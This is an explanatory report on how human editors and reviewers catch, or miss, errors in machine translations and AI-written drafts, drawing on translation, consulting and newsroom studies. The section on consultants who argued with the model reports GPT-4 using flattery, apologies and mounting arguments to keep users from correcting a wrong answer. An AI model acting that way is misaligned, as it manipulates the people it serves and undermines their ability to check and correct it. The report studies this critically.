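In one experiment, telling people that AI had generated some of the statements they were rating did not change how much they agreed with stereotypes or how long they spent on them. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate their agreement with 40 statements about men and women. Half were stereotypes taken from Google's autocomplete function, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and half were accurate statements written by people. In one round, the researchers told participants that some of the statements came from AI, but not which ones, and in the other they said nothing about the source.

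Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI text less closely than human text. Their experiment can't show that, since nobody read the same statement under a human label and an AI label. It does show mild resistance to the content itself. When participants had no information about the source, they typically rated the stereotypes 3 out of 5, meaning they neither agreed nor disagreed, and the accurate statements 4. However, the stereotypes were blunt generalisations about men and women, which are much easier to spot than a missing finding.

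Distrusting the AI only partly helped participants in Wilson and colleagues' study. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 percentage points when the severe bias followed familiar stereotypes, compared with 49 points when it ran against them. This exploratory analysis suggests that sceptics notice slant only when they expect it.

Disagreement with the text itself may be more useful. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people whose views the assistant contradicted accepted fewer suggestions and were three times as likely to object to their balance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers notice slant at the same rates, 10% if they share the draft's view and 30% if they don't, and that their misses are independent. The chance that at least one of two like-minded reviewers notices is

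1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

With one reviewer from each side, it is

1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%.

The real advantage of a mixed pair is probably larger, because two people with the same outlook are likely to miss the same things. But someone who dislikes a fair draft may also call it slanted, just as the sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected correct figures more often. The department would then need someone with authority to settle the argument, and that person would have to read the survey. For the housing note, a good second reader might be an adviser who helps tenants with late benefit payments, who would see straight away that the summary never mentions them.

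## What light editing leaves in machine translations

A translation that drops the word "not" is wrong, whereas whether a summary is balanced can be a matter of opinion. The translation trade has also sold light editing of machine drafts as a service with its own definition and price for longer than any other trade. Translators call this work post-editing. The editor typically sees the source text and the machine translation in separate columns, and overwrites the translation where it needs correcting.

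### Light and full post-editing

ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing machine translations, defines full post-editing as editing that aims for a product comparable to a human translation, and light post-editing as aiming for "a merely comprehensible text" (ISO, 2017). In its service description, *what is the difference between light and full post editing*, the agency greatcontent recommends light post-editing for urgent texts and for texts the customer only wants to read in-house, and full post-editing for anything the customer will send out.

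The junior colleague improved the sentences in the housing note but didn't check its content, which is nearly the opposite of light post-editing. A light post-editor may leave a clumsy sentence alone if readers can understand it, but ISO includes checking accuracy among the purposes of all post-editing.

The requirements of ISO 18587 apply only to full post-editing, and an annex offers guidance on light post-editing. An agency that promises work "to ISO 18587" should therefore be selling full post-editing. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) lists six kinds of competence that editors need, which are translation, language and text, research, culture, technology, and the subject of the text. ISO asks the same of people who translate from scratch. Post-editors must also know the common errors of machine translation, which Yamada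 considers hard to teach because the systems change so quickly. ISO has marked the standard for revision.

### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Yamada's own experiment took place in 2017, soon after Google Translate had switched from a statistical method to a neural network. Twenty-eight students of English at a Japanese university had a week to edit Google Translate's Japanese version of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. They had the English text and were told to do a full post-edit. Yamada compared their results with those of 43 similar students who had edited the older system's translation of the same passage in 2014.

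| | Older system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Share the students corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The better, neural system left students with fewer errors to find, and they corrected a smaller share of them. The final texts still had fewer than half as many major errors, so readers gained from the change. The fall in the correction rate is less certain, because it rests on one passage with ten major errors and, in the conclusion, Yamada describes the difference as not significant. Individual students corrected from 40% to 90% of the neural system's errors. Yamada's 85% benchmark for professionals comes from a different study, of translations into Italian.

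One sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors the students left. In the English, Apple's Gil Amelio "turned to NeXT Computer" when Apple's own operating system had failed, but in the Japanese he moved to NeXT, as if changing jobs. The Japanese sounded natural, and the students edited this sentence less than average. They edited another sentence more than average but often replaced one wrong verb with another. Jobs was credited as executive producer of *Toy Story*, but the machine translation had him joining as a member, and some students changed this to investing money.

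The older system's errors included untranslated words and broken syntax, which are easy to spot. The neural system produced much the same mix of error types as students did when they translated for themselves, with mistranslation the most common. A student who misunderstands "turned to" in the same way the machine mistranslated it will see no error when comparing the translation with the source.

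Results from Hungarian trainees also show how editing changes the mix of errors. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) reports that, at the end of their second year, the 16 trainees who edited machine output left an average of 6.44 accuracy errors and 2.05 fluency errors, while the 11 who translated from scratch left 8.32 and 4.91. Post-editing did no harm here and probably helped. But the edited texts had about three accuracy errors for every fluency error, compared with 1.7 in the texts translated from scratch. Someone who relies on awkward sentences to find errors in meaning would have fewer clues.

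Readers do seem to use fluency in this way. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), a research review, reports that awkward language lowers people's trust in a translation more than wrong meaning does, although wrong meaning can mislead them more. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. They used translations from language models such as GPT-4, including some with errors the researchers had induced. Visitors saw a Spanish message with its English translation, judged the translation and chose which of two pictures matched the message. In one example, the Spanish message said that a woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English had "write" instead of "stepped on". The right picture showed a decorated floor, and the wrong one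 showed notes stuck to a wall.

Visitors who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but not wrong meaning. Misleading translations made them choose the wrong picture more often but did not make them less confident. Only those with a high level of Spanish noticed both kinds of error. That group had just 36 people, and none of the visitors were editing, but the result suggests that a colleague with school Spanish who is asked to "look over" a translation may miss errors in meaning.

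### A missing "no"

One sentence from a medical abstract shows how little a reader may have to go on. The English was "No significant differences were found with respect to principal diagnoses". The researchers behind Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, took a machine translation of it into Dutch and deleted one word, "geen", which means "no". Translated back into English, the result was:

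> Significant differences were found with respect to the most important diagnoses.

A Dutch editor who reads only the translation will find correct grammar, the right medical terms and an ordinary research finding. Light editing might shorten "with respect to", but the editor can find the error only by checking the English sentence, which begins with "No", unless another sentence in the abstract contradicts the translated one.

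The sentence was one of 13 places where Sarti and colleagues planted a critical error. They then had 24 professional translators, half working into Dutch and half into Italian, edit the texts with the English alongside. Only ten restored the missing "no", although they could all have found the error by comparing the translation with the English. The others may have been reading the translation and checking the English only when something seemed odd.

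Six of the translators had no help finding the 13 errors, and they corrected 44% of them. All six fixed a phrase that was not in the source, but only one fixed a pair of swapped numbers, and all six left the same three of the four wrong acronyms uncorrected. The percentages are rough because there were so few translators and errors. Still, the translators were professionals, and most of them regularly edited machine translations. Faster translators did not improve the texts any less than slower ones.

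The other 18 translators saw highlights on words that might be wrong, and corrected between 60% and 63% of the planted errors. One automatic method highlighted all 13 errors, but the translators who used it still left 40% of them in place. It also highlighted between 16% and 20% of the text, so most of what it marked was harmless, and translators complained that highlights "often weren't actual mistakes". Most also said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The correction rates suggest the highlights did help, so the translators, like the estate agents with the listed price, may have misjudged what influenced them. Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), who tried highlights and corrections generated by a language model, note that there is still limited evidence that such aids are useful.

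An office where nobody reads Dutch could have a machine translate the Dutch back into English. The missing "no" would then show up as a conflict between two English sentences. Evidence on this method is mixed. Sarti and colleagues cite one study in which back-translation helped physicians identify critical errors and another in which it made users more confident without improving the translations.

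### Subject experts and translators

Knowing the subject can matter more than knowing how to translate. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups edit French machine translations of English research abstracts about language technology. One group consisted of 16 researchers in that field. The other had four people from the world of translation, a mixture of translators, linguists, students and teachers. For 24 of the translations that both groups had edited, the team checked what happened to each faulty passage:

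| Outcome | Subject experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Left unchanged | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| New errors in correct passages | 33 | 26 |

The translators left almost twice as many faults untouched as the experts did. Many of the faults were wrong technical terms, which a translator without training in the field has little reason to question. Minder and colleagues had also encouraged the experts to edit translations of their own papers, so they knew what the text was supposed to mean, as doctors do when they check notes of their own consultations. But the experts also changed more passages that had been correct, usually to something equally good but sometimes to a new error. A larger share of the errors in the experts' finished texts concerned meaning, including omissions.

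Both groups clearly improved the translations. On a 100-point scale based on the number and severity of errors, the drafts averaged 62, the translators' versions 78 and the experts' versions 87. A popular automatic quality score, calculated over all the edited texts, rose by less than one point for either group. An agency that relied on that score might decide it didn't need editors.

The correction rates from Yamada, Sarti and Minder come from dedicated translation systems, so we can't tell from them how many errors editors miss when a large language model does the translating. If language models make fewer errors but equally fluent ones, editors will most likely catch a smaller share of them and readers will still get a better text, as in Yamada's table.

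### Who pays to correct the gender

An editor can miss some errors even after carefully comparing the translation with the source. The English "assistant professor" doesn't indicate whether the person is a man or a woman, but Italian, Spanish and German usually require a choice, and machine translation tends to use the masculine. An editor who compares "worked as assistant professor" with a masculine Italian version will find nothing wrong unless they know that the professor is a woman.

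Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured the extra work this creates. They asked 88 people to lightly post-edit Google Translate's output in those three languages and told them the gender of the person in each sentence. Different participants edited the same sentences for a woman and for a man. A set of 250 sentences took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes to edit for the feminine versions and 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine ones. Editors had to change 221 of the feminine sentences and 64 of the masculine ones. The paper's introduction reports four times as many edits for feminine versions, but its averages give about three. The gap was smallest where the English contained a clue such as "she", though feminine versions still took 36% longer.

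The researchers also gave one set of English-to-Italian sentences to both professional translators and high-school students. The professionals changed 243 of the 250 feminine sentences, and the students changed 242. In the masculine versions, where the gender was usually right already, the professionals changed 70 sentences and the students 38. Savoldi and colleagues observed that the students fixed almost nothing but gendered words and did not try to make the rest more accurate. Some of the professionals' extra changes were probably matters of taste, but the students seem to have thought their job was only to fix the one kind of error they had heard about.

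At a flat rate of 3.15 cents a word, which Savoldi and colleagues consider realistic, a translator earns about €177 for a text of 5,629 words, whether it describes a woman or a man. If the price depends on the amount of editing, the feminine version costs the customer about €203, or 14% more. But in the three English-to-Italian sets that the professionals edited, the feminine versions took 78% more editing time. The translator is therefore unpaid for all of the extra time under the flat rate and for most of it under the other scheme. A flat rate also gives the translator a reason to correct less, which can leave a woman's biography describing her as a man.

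### When lower quality is a fair bargain

The translation trade has good reasons for light post-editing. As ISO points out, machine translation makes translation cheaper and faster, and lets customers translate material that would otherwise stay untranslated. A tenant who reads no English may be much better off with an imperfect version of the housing note than with none. Editing every hotel review to a publishable standard would waste money, and Xiao and colleagues cite surveys in which UK residents were highly satisfied with machine translation for low-stakes purposes.

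When the alternative is a translation from scratch, the choice depends on what the remaining errors cost. Let s be the money that light post-editing saves, m the number of additional serious errors it leaves and c the average cost of one such error. Light post-editing is worthwhile when

m × c < s.

At the rates Savoldi and colleagues use, 1,000 words cost €90 to translate from scratch and €31.50 to post-edit lightly, a saving of €58.50. If light post-editing leaves one additional serious error in a hotel review, that error will probably cost readers far less than €58.50 in total. In a city's letter about a deadline for claiming benefits, such an error could cost one tenant several hundred euros, while the city would keep the saving.

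Light post-editing is fairest when the buyer is also the reader, because the buyer then gets both the saving and the errors, and can ask for a better translation if something looks important. This supports greatcontent's advice to keep light post-editing for in-house use.

Disclosure has become harder, though. A customer who orders "a merely comprehensible text" expects clumsy sentences, but a current system's draft may read well before anyone has edited it. An honest notice would therefore have to state whether anyone has compared the translation with the original, and where to find the original. Such a notice might still not help much, because general warnings about AI had little effect in the experiments on slanted writing, and a reader who knows no English could not check a doubtful sentence against the original.

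The housing department could reasonably use lightly edited machine translations to sort letters from tenants who write in Polish. Someone who reads Polish should look at the original before the department refuses a repair or starts an eviction because of something in a letter.

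## Whether editing by professionals improves AI drafts

Editing improved the machine translations in Minder and colleagues' study, but those drafts needed a lot of fixing. Editing may make a draft worse when it is already better than anything the editor would write.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Yale that seems to show this happening. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either without AI or with one of thirteen language models. The models ranged from Llama-2 to GPT-5, according to *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali's summary on the forum LessWrong. Most participants came from Prolific, but they had to earn over $40,000 and pass a screening that about 90% of applicants failed. Each task took around 26 minutes and paid $15. Graders with over five years' experience in the field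 marked the work out of 7, and a mark of 5 or more earned another $15.

In five of the nine tasks, the brief contained everything the participant needed. One task was to write a memo choosing between three steel suppliers, and another was to write a plan to rescue a skincare brand after a viral complaint. For these five, Merali also had the graders mark answers the models wrote alone.

| Who did the work | Average mark (0 to 7) |
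|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| People with AI | 4.3 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |

People with a weak model did better than the people or the model would have done alone. People with a strong model also got 4.3, well below the model's own mark. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the model's own marks by 0.51 points but changed its users' marks by −0.03, effectively zero. Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" the best models' work. They also seem to have passed up money, since anyone with one of the strongest models could probably have earned the bonus by pasting in the brief and submitting the reply.

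### Whether the participants were editing at all

Participants had a chatbot, which they could question as they liked or ignore, but no draft to edit. They rated their use of it at 3.6 out of 5. The models working alone got the full task in a single prompt. A consultant who asked the chatbot for a few ideas and then wrote the memo never had the six-point answer, so can't have made it worse. Merali does not compare what the chatbot wrote with what people submitted, and says in the LessWrong summary that the mechanism is unknown. The trial is good evidence that people fail to get the full benefit of strong models, but much weaker evidence that editing harms a draft.

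Readers on LessWrong also questioned the flat line, and one thought that removing either of two outlying models might change the result. The estimate comes from 167 marked answers, and its margin of error runs from a fall of 0.33 points to a rise of 0.27 for each tenfold increase in computing power. People may therefore have kept up to about half of the models' 0.51-point improvement, but probably not all of it, because 0.51 is well outside that range. The marks for individual models are less certain because each is based on only about ten answers.

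The comparison may also not have been part of the original plan. Merali's public registration of the trial (2025) lists time, earnings and marks as the main outcomes but does not mention marking the models' own answers, although part of the registration is private.

### Graders' tastes and the choice of tasks

Merali does not report whether the graders knew which answers came from a model alone. Even if they didn't know, they may have rewarded the way models write. The briefs listed points to cover, and a model will usually cover them all in tidy order. An editor who cuts that answer down to the two points that matter may lose marks.

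Taste probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since some tasks had answers that were plainly right or wrong. In one, an online grocer showed a new checkout page to 1,000 visitors and the old page to another 1,000. Of those who saw the new page, 14.2% bought something, compared with 12.5% for the old page. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a memo that calls the new page a proven success is wrong however well it reads, and an experienced data analyst should notice the error. Results for each task would help settle the question, but the paper reports only averages.

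The marking rules may also have encouraged rewriting. Marks of 0 or 1 earned nothing, and Merali writes that they typically reflected a failure to follow instructions or "evidence of bot usage". It is unclear what "bot usage" meant in a trial that supplied a chatbot, or what participants heard about it. Participants who feared losing pay for sounding like a machine would have had good reason to rewrite even a good draft.

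The choice of tasks also favoured the models. A person has little to add when the brief contains everything relevant, whereas the employee who helped to run the tenants' survey has information that the model lacks. The other four tasks needed outside documents or software, and one of them was much closer to the housing note. Participants played a manager who suspects that AI wrote an analyst's report on whether a textile firm should expand into Greece, and who has to correct the report's figures using two long International Monetary Fund reports. This is substantive review, but Merali gives no separate result for it. Across the four tasks, access to AI raised marks by only 0.27 points, which could be due to chance.

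The flat line does not hold for all work with AI. In an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that a tenfold increase in computing power raised the marks of translators using the models by a modest 0.18 standard deviations.

### Editing scientific abstracts

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* comes closer to testing editing itself, because everyone started from a finished draft. The researchers gave 297 people with a background in computer science three abstracts each to edit, along with extracts from the papers. Some got the published abstracts and others got versions written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half knew whether a person or an AI had written their drafts. Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing where the draft came from, and decided by majority whether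 to accept it. The researchers paid each editor $15, plus another $15 if the reviewers accepted an abstract picked at random from that editor's three.

| Draft | Editors knew the source | Average characters changed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Among people who did not know who had written the drafts, those given AI drafts changed about 65 fewer characters than those given human drafts, and found the drafts more readable. Editors with doctorates, however, changed the AI's abstracts more than the human ones. Many changes were small, such as "overcomes" for "circumvents". Telling people that AI had written the draft reduced their editing slightly, although the difference could be due to chance. The paper's conclusion incorrectly states that AI drafts received more edits when people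 knew the source.

Acceptance hardly depended on who had written the draft. Abstracts with more changes were more likely to be accepted, which might mean that editing helped or that better writers edit more. But the group that made the fewest changes had the highest acceptance rate, so the amount of editing is a poor guide to its value here, as it was with doctors' notes.

No reviewer saw an unedited AI abstract, so the experiment can't show whether editing improved them. The scoring provides a rough baseline for the human drafts. Reviewers accepted an abstract if they rated it above 50, where 50 meant "as good as the published version". An unedited published abstract should therefore score exactly 50 and be rejected, but reviewers accepted almost three-quarters of the edited ones. Either people recruited online improved most of the abstracts from leading conferences, or reviewers tended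 to favour whichever version they knew to be edited. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and would also have inflated the acceptance rates for the AI drafts.

### A case designed to mislead GPT-4

In 2023, researchers and the Boston Consulting Group tested 758 of the firm's consultants, some of whom had GPT-4, then the most capable model available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4 raised the quality of work on designing and marketing a new shoe from 4.4 to between 5.7 and 5.9 out of 10.

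The other half of the consultants had to decide which of a clothing company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had designed this case so that the model would get it wrong. A spreadsheet appeared to contain all the information needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

| Consultants | Correct recommendation | Coherence (1 to 10) | Minutes taken |
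|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 |
| With GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it | 60.0% | 7.3 | 26 |

Training in prompting did not protect the consultants and may have made them trust the model more, although the difference between the two AI groups is not quite statistically significant. Consultants with less time at the firm were 12 percentage points less likely to be right, averaged over all three groups.

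Other consultants and business students rated the coherence of the recommendations without knowing the right answer. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 7 after statistical adjustment, while correct ones written without it averaged 6.0. A manager who judged the memos on how well they were argued would therefore tend to prefer the wrong ones. The same preference could have raised the models' marks in the Yale trial, at least on tasks such as the crisis memo, which had no right answer to check against.

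None of this shows how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers chose the case for its difficulty. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explained in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that it had been hard to find a task that consultants could do but the model could not. Such a task would be harder to find now, since the best model tested in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored above 87% on 615 questions from business school cases. A current model might well account for the interview notes properly.

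### Consultants who argued with the model

Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a follow-up study of conversations in which 72 of the BCG consultants tried to check GPT-4's answer. The model first defended its recommendation with more statistics. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion. It then broadened its arguments, citing its own calculations and using "we". The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

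Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 for the clothing case, so the 72 were probably the minority who pushed back. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says that people end up persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. Walsh does not say how many of the 72 gave in, or whether they did worse than colleagues who never objected, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of arguments in the model's replies than of their effect on the consultants.

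The commentator Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may have no correct answer. He is right about the model's age, and newer ones may concede more readily. The second objection is weaker, because 84.5% of the consultants working without AI reached the answer the researchers intended.

Regardless of how newer models behave, asking a model to defend its own draft is a poor way to check it. A housing employee who asks the model whether 41% is right may get a confident explanation of why it is, but would find 14% in the survey. Walsh relays similar advice to check facts outside the chat, and also recommends that organisations have a separate AI criticise the output, much as some newsrooms run automated checks before an editor sees the copy.

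### What junior consultants proposed

In July and August 2023, the researchers also interviewed 78 junior consultants who had taken part in the experiment, all with one or two years' experience. They asked what problems AI might cause with managers and how to prevent them. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* reports that the juniors mostly suggested changing how people work on a given project, such as training users to check the results or using AI to improve text a person had written instead of having it write from scratch. Experts would rather change the system, by choosing tasks where errors are tolerable and models that link each claim to a source.

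The researchers compared these ideas with expert advice, not with results, so the interviews do not show that the juniors' safeguards fail. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, AI changed readers' impressions less when it started from the person's own paragraph, which gives some support to having people write first. But source links would help a reviewer more than a reminder to be careful, because they make it quicker to find the 14%. The juniors may also have proposed changes to their own routines because a new employee can decide to read more closely but usually can't choose the software or stop the department using it for eviction letters.

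### Average quality and rare serious errors

Even if editing did lower the average quality of AI drafts, it could still be worth having for the serious errors it stops. Average marks are almost useless for detecting this benefit. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, each costing three marks out of 7, and that editors catch 40% of them. Catching them raises the average by

0.05 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.06 marks.

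A difference of 0.06 marks is easy to miss beside the drop of more than one mark that Merali attributes to people using the strongest models. But over 1,000 drafts, it represents twenty serious errors that never reached a reader. Graders may not deduct the three marks for such an error, because they can miss it themselves, as the coherence ratings in the BCG experiment suggest.

To decide whether editing is worthwhile, an organisation has to count the errors separately. Let p and d again be the share of drafts with a serious error and the detection rate, and let n be the share of all drafts into which the editor introduces a new error. If an error that gets out costs c minutes, editing takes t minutes, and any loss of quality is as bad as losing a minutes, then editing is worth having when

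(pd − n)c > t + a.

With the same 5% and 40%, if the harm from an error, c, is 600 minutes and editing adds new errors to 1% of drafts, the left side is 6 minutes per draft. Editing is then worthwhile if it takes four minutes and does little harm to the prose, but not if it takes ten. For a note about a summer fête, c might be 20 minutes, and the department would do better to leave a good draft alone. For a letter about losing a home, c is so large that even a clumsy edit is worthwhile if it catches more serious errors than it adds.

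An organisation may be able to reduce errors without making the prose worse by asking reviewers to check a draft against its sources, correct what is wrong or missing, and otherwise leave the wording alone. Light editing changes the wording without checking the content, even though a strong model may already write better than the editor. The Yale trial can't show which kinds of change lowered the marks, so the advantage of leaving the wording alone is still a guess.

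### What a trial would have to measure

To settle whether professional editing improves AI drafts, researchers would have to randomly assign real AI drafts to go out unchanged, receive light editing, or receive substantive review with the sources at hand. They would keep the text from before and after. Graders who did not know which version they had would rate its quality, and other people, working from the sources without a deadline, would list its serious errors, including any the editor had added. The researchers would also time the editing and repeat the trial with weaker and stronger models.

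Serious errors should be about as rare as they are at work, since rarity itself may lower the detection rate. That makes the trial large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% of drafts with a serious error to 3%, at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500 drafts.

The figure would be even higher if each editor handled many drafts, because one person's results tend to be similar. Merali's comparison had 167 answers from people with AI. A large organisation that already produces thousands of drafts a year could run such a trial on its own work, provided that it checked the unedited drafts for serious errors before releasing them.

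## How newsrooms check AI-written copy

A daily newspaper produces enough text for a trial of this kind, but none of the three Norwegian news organisations that Christoph Trattner questioned had even timed its checks. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) therefore relies on staff estimates. Trattner heads a media technology research centre at the University of Bergen and discloses ties to all three organisations. Schibsted Media and the regional daily Bergens Tidende help fund the centre, and Trattner is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper.

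Reporters at Bergens Tidende publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper does not currently let AI write them, but AI does write a short version of the finished story. The reporter checks that version, then an editor checks it again. The paper's development editor estimated how long this takes:

| Task | Minutes per story |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 |
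| Reporter checks the AI's version | A few seconds to 2 |
| Editor checks the AI's version | 1 to 2 |

On these estimates, AI saves a reporter between one and nearly five minutes a story, or between 15 and 100 minutes a day across the newsroom. The editor's time doesn't affect that saving if editors would also have read a version written by a person. If they wouldn't have, and each check takes two minutes, the newspaper's staff take four minutes to check a story that takes three to five minutes to write.

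The development editor also guessed that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because it has clumsy grammar or misses what the reporter considers the most important point. Invented facts almost never appear, and the newspaper's staff know of no critical mistake it has published this way. These figures include only faults that someone noticed, but reporters are well placed to notice a missing main point because they know what the story was about.

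### Reviewers who did the original work

To check a draft, a reviewer has to know what it ought to say. Reporters who have just finished a story already know, while anyone else has to read the story first and may have to go back to the interviews. Lijo's formula for the chance of finding a fault within V minutes gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that κ, the average time it takes to find the fault, is half a minute for the reporter and five minutes for a colleague. If each spends two minutes on the check, their chances of finding it are:

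reporter: 1 − e^(−2/0.5) = 98%

colleague: 1 − e^(−2/5) = 33%

With these illustrative values of κ, the colleague would need twenty minutes to do as well as the reporter does in two.

Trattner contrasts the newsroom with two surveys of office workers. The software company Workday found that employees at large companies spent nearly 40% of the time AI saved them on rework. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 American employees, who reported that each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't took almost two hours to deal with. Trattner attributes the difference to office staff often having to check work they did not do. But the surveys concern longer documents, so length may account for much of it.

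Short summaries may also contain fewer errors. Johanna Johansson, who works in Schibsted's AI unit, told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common", but she was speaking of AI-generated content in general. Futurism's *No AI Was Used in the Making of This Article* describes a test in which models from 2024 and 2025 wrote short summaries of local government meetings with almost no hallucinations, but did badly with scientific research. Narrow tasks can still produce errors, however. Bloomberg began adding AI summaries to its articles in January 2025, and by the end of March The Washington Times (2025) had found at least 20 that Bloomberg had to remove after publication. To separate the two explanations, a newsroom could plant the same errors in several summaries and have reporters check summaries of both their own stories and their colleagues'.

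Reporters can miss errors in AI-written versions of their own stories. McClatchy, which owns the *Sacramento Bee*, uses an AI tool to turn reporters' stories into versions for different audiences. *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that one version at the *Bee*, about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed this version, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake. McClatchy's head of local news described the later change as a clarification, made because an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from.

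The details in that sentence probably came from the reporters' own work, so they would have looked familiar even when attached to the wrong woman. Similarly, people who know that Noah built the ark often miss the error when asked how many animals Moses took on it. McClatchy had also told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", which gave them less reason to check for mistakes.

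Since January 2026, an "AI rewrite specialist" at Cleveland.com has used a version of ChatGPT to turn reporters' material into articles. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that the specialist and the reporter both verify the result, including the quotations, which the AI is most likely to get wrong. The two should complement each other, because the specialist sees the AI's typical mistakes every day and the reporter knows what people said. The editor who oversees the desk said that reporters had gained an extra day for work in the field and that no errors had been published. But the desk was then about six weeks old, and some errors may have gone unnoticed.

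Chris Quinn, who edits the site, has raised the idea of giving the specialist's job to new graduates so that they learn what makes a good story. Their inexperience might do little harm as long as the reporter keeps checking every article. One reporter used the time she saved to visit families worried about losing their farmland. A graduate could not tell from the draft whether the AI had correctly reported what they told her, and would have to check her notes or ask her.

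### Automated checks before human review

VG, Norway's largest newspaper and also part of Schibsted, publishes about 200 articles a day and uses AI to propose headlines, search terms and similar details for them. A second model checks the suggestions first, so journalists don't have to read the ones it rejects. Trattner reports that in October 2026 it rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, as does an editor in some newsrooms, so the people responsible for the story still make the final decision.

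One in six is a rejection rate, which does not reveal the second model's detection rate. In an invented example, 110 of 600 suggestions are faulty and the second model rejects 100:

| What the second model rejects | Faulty suggestions that reach journalists |
|---|---|
| 100 faulty and no sound ones | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| 40 faulty and 60 sound ones | 70 of 500 (14%) |

The published rate fits both rows. To find out which is closer to the truth, Schibsted would need people to check one random sample of the suggestions the second model passed and another of those it rejected.

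Even a good filter makes journalists less likely to catch the faults that remain, because people miss more of what is rare. Suppose journalists would catch 60% of the faults without the filter but only 30% with it. Without it, 44 of the 110 faulty suggestions would get through. With the filter in the first row, 7 would, not counting faults in the suggestions that replace the hundred rejected ones, so the filter is still well worth having. It would help less if both models misread an article in the same way, or if journalists assumed a headline was right because it had passed the filter. A headline can also be accurate but slanted, and people often fail to notice slant in AI suggestions.

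Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check. Editors at Fjell-Ljom tried AI on hundreds of stories and concluded that a newsroom needs control of the workflow as well as a good model (Vold, 2026, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*).

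Control of the workflow depends on staff knowing the rules. *Redaktører og journalister lever i to ulike KI-virkeligheter* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that one in four Norwegian journalists does not know whether their workplace has AI guidelines. It also reports that 88% of editors are positive about using AI, compared with 64% of journalists. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people with less favourable views of AI caught more errors. If that holds in newsrooms, the editors who make the final check may be somewhat less alert to errors than reporters, although they have more power to stop a story.

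### Fifty-two stories under one name

The business site Quartz credited one writer with at least 52 articles on 8 October 2026, according to Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*. The writer's subjects range from the best dog breeds for children to cybersecurity, and Waugh estimates the output at around 20,000 words a day. An eight-hour day without breaks would leave

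480 / 52 ≈ 9.2 minutes

for each article, including the time needed to choose the subject, produce the draft and publish it.

Most of the articles are rewrites of other outlets' reporting, so the writer can check them against the originals. An average article would be about 385 words long. At 240 words a minute, it takes just over a minute and a half to read, and an 800-word source takes more than three. That leaves about four minutes for everything else, enough for a quick comparison but hardly for a phone call. With κ at five minutes, by Lijo's formula, a reviewer needs eleven and a half minutes per article for a 90% chance of finding a fault, so checking 52 articles to that standard would take ten hours.

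Comparing an AI rewrite with its source can show only whether the two agree, not whether the source is accurate. Gizmodo's *Quartz’s New AI Slop Is Regurgitated AI Slop* reported that an earlier AI writer at Quartz, under the site's previous owner, used some sources that were themselves AI-generated.

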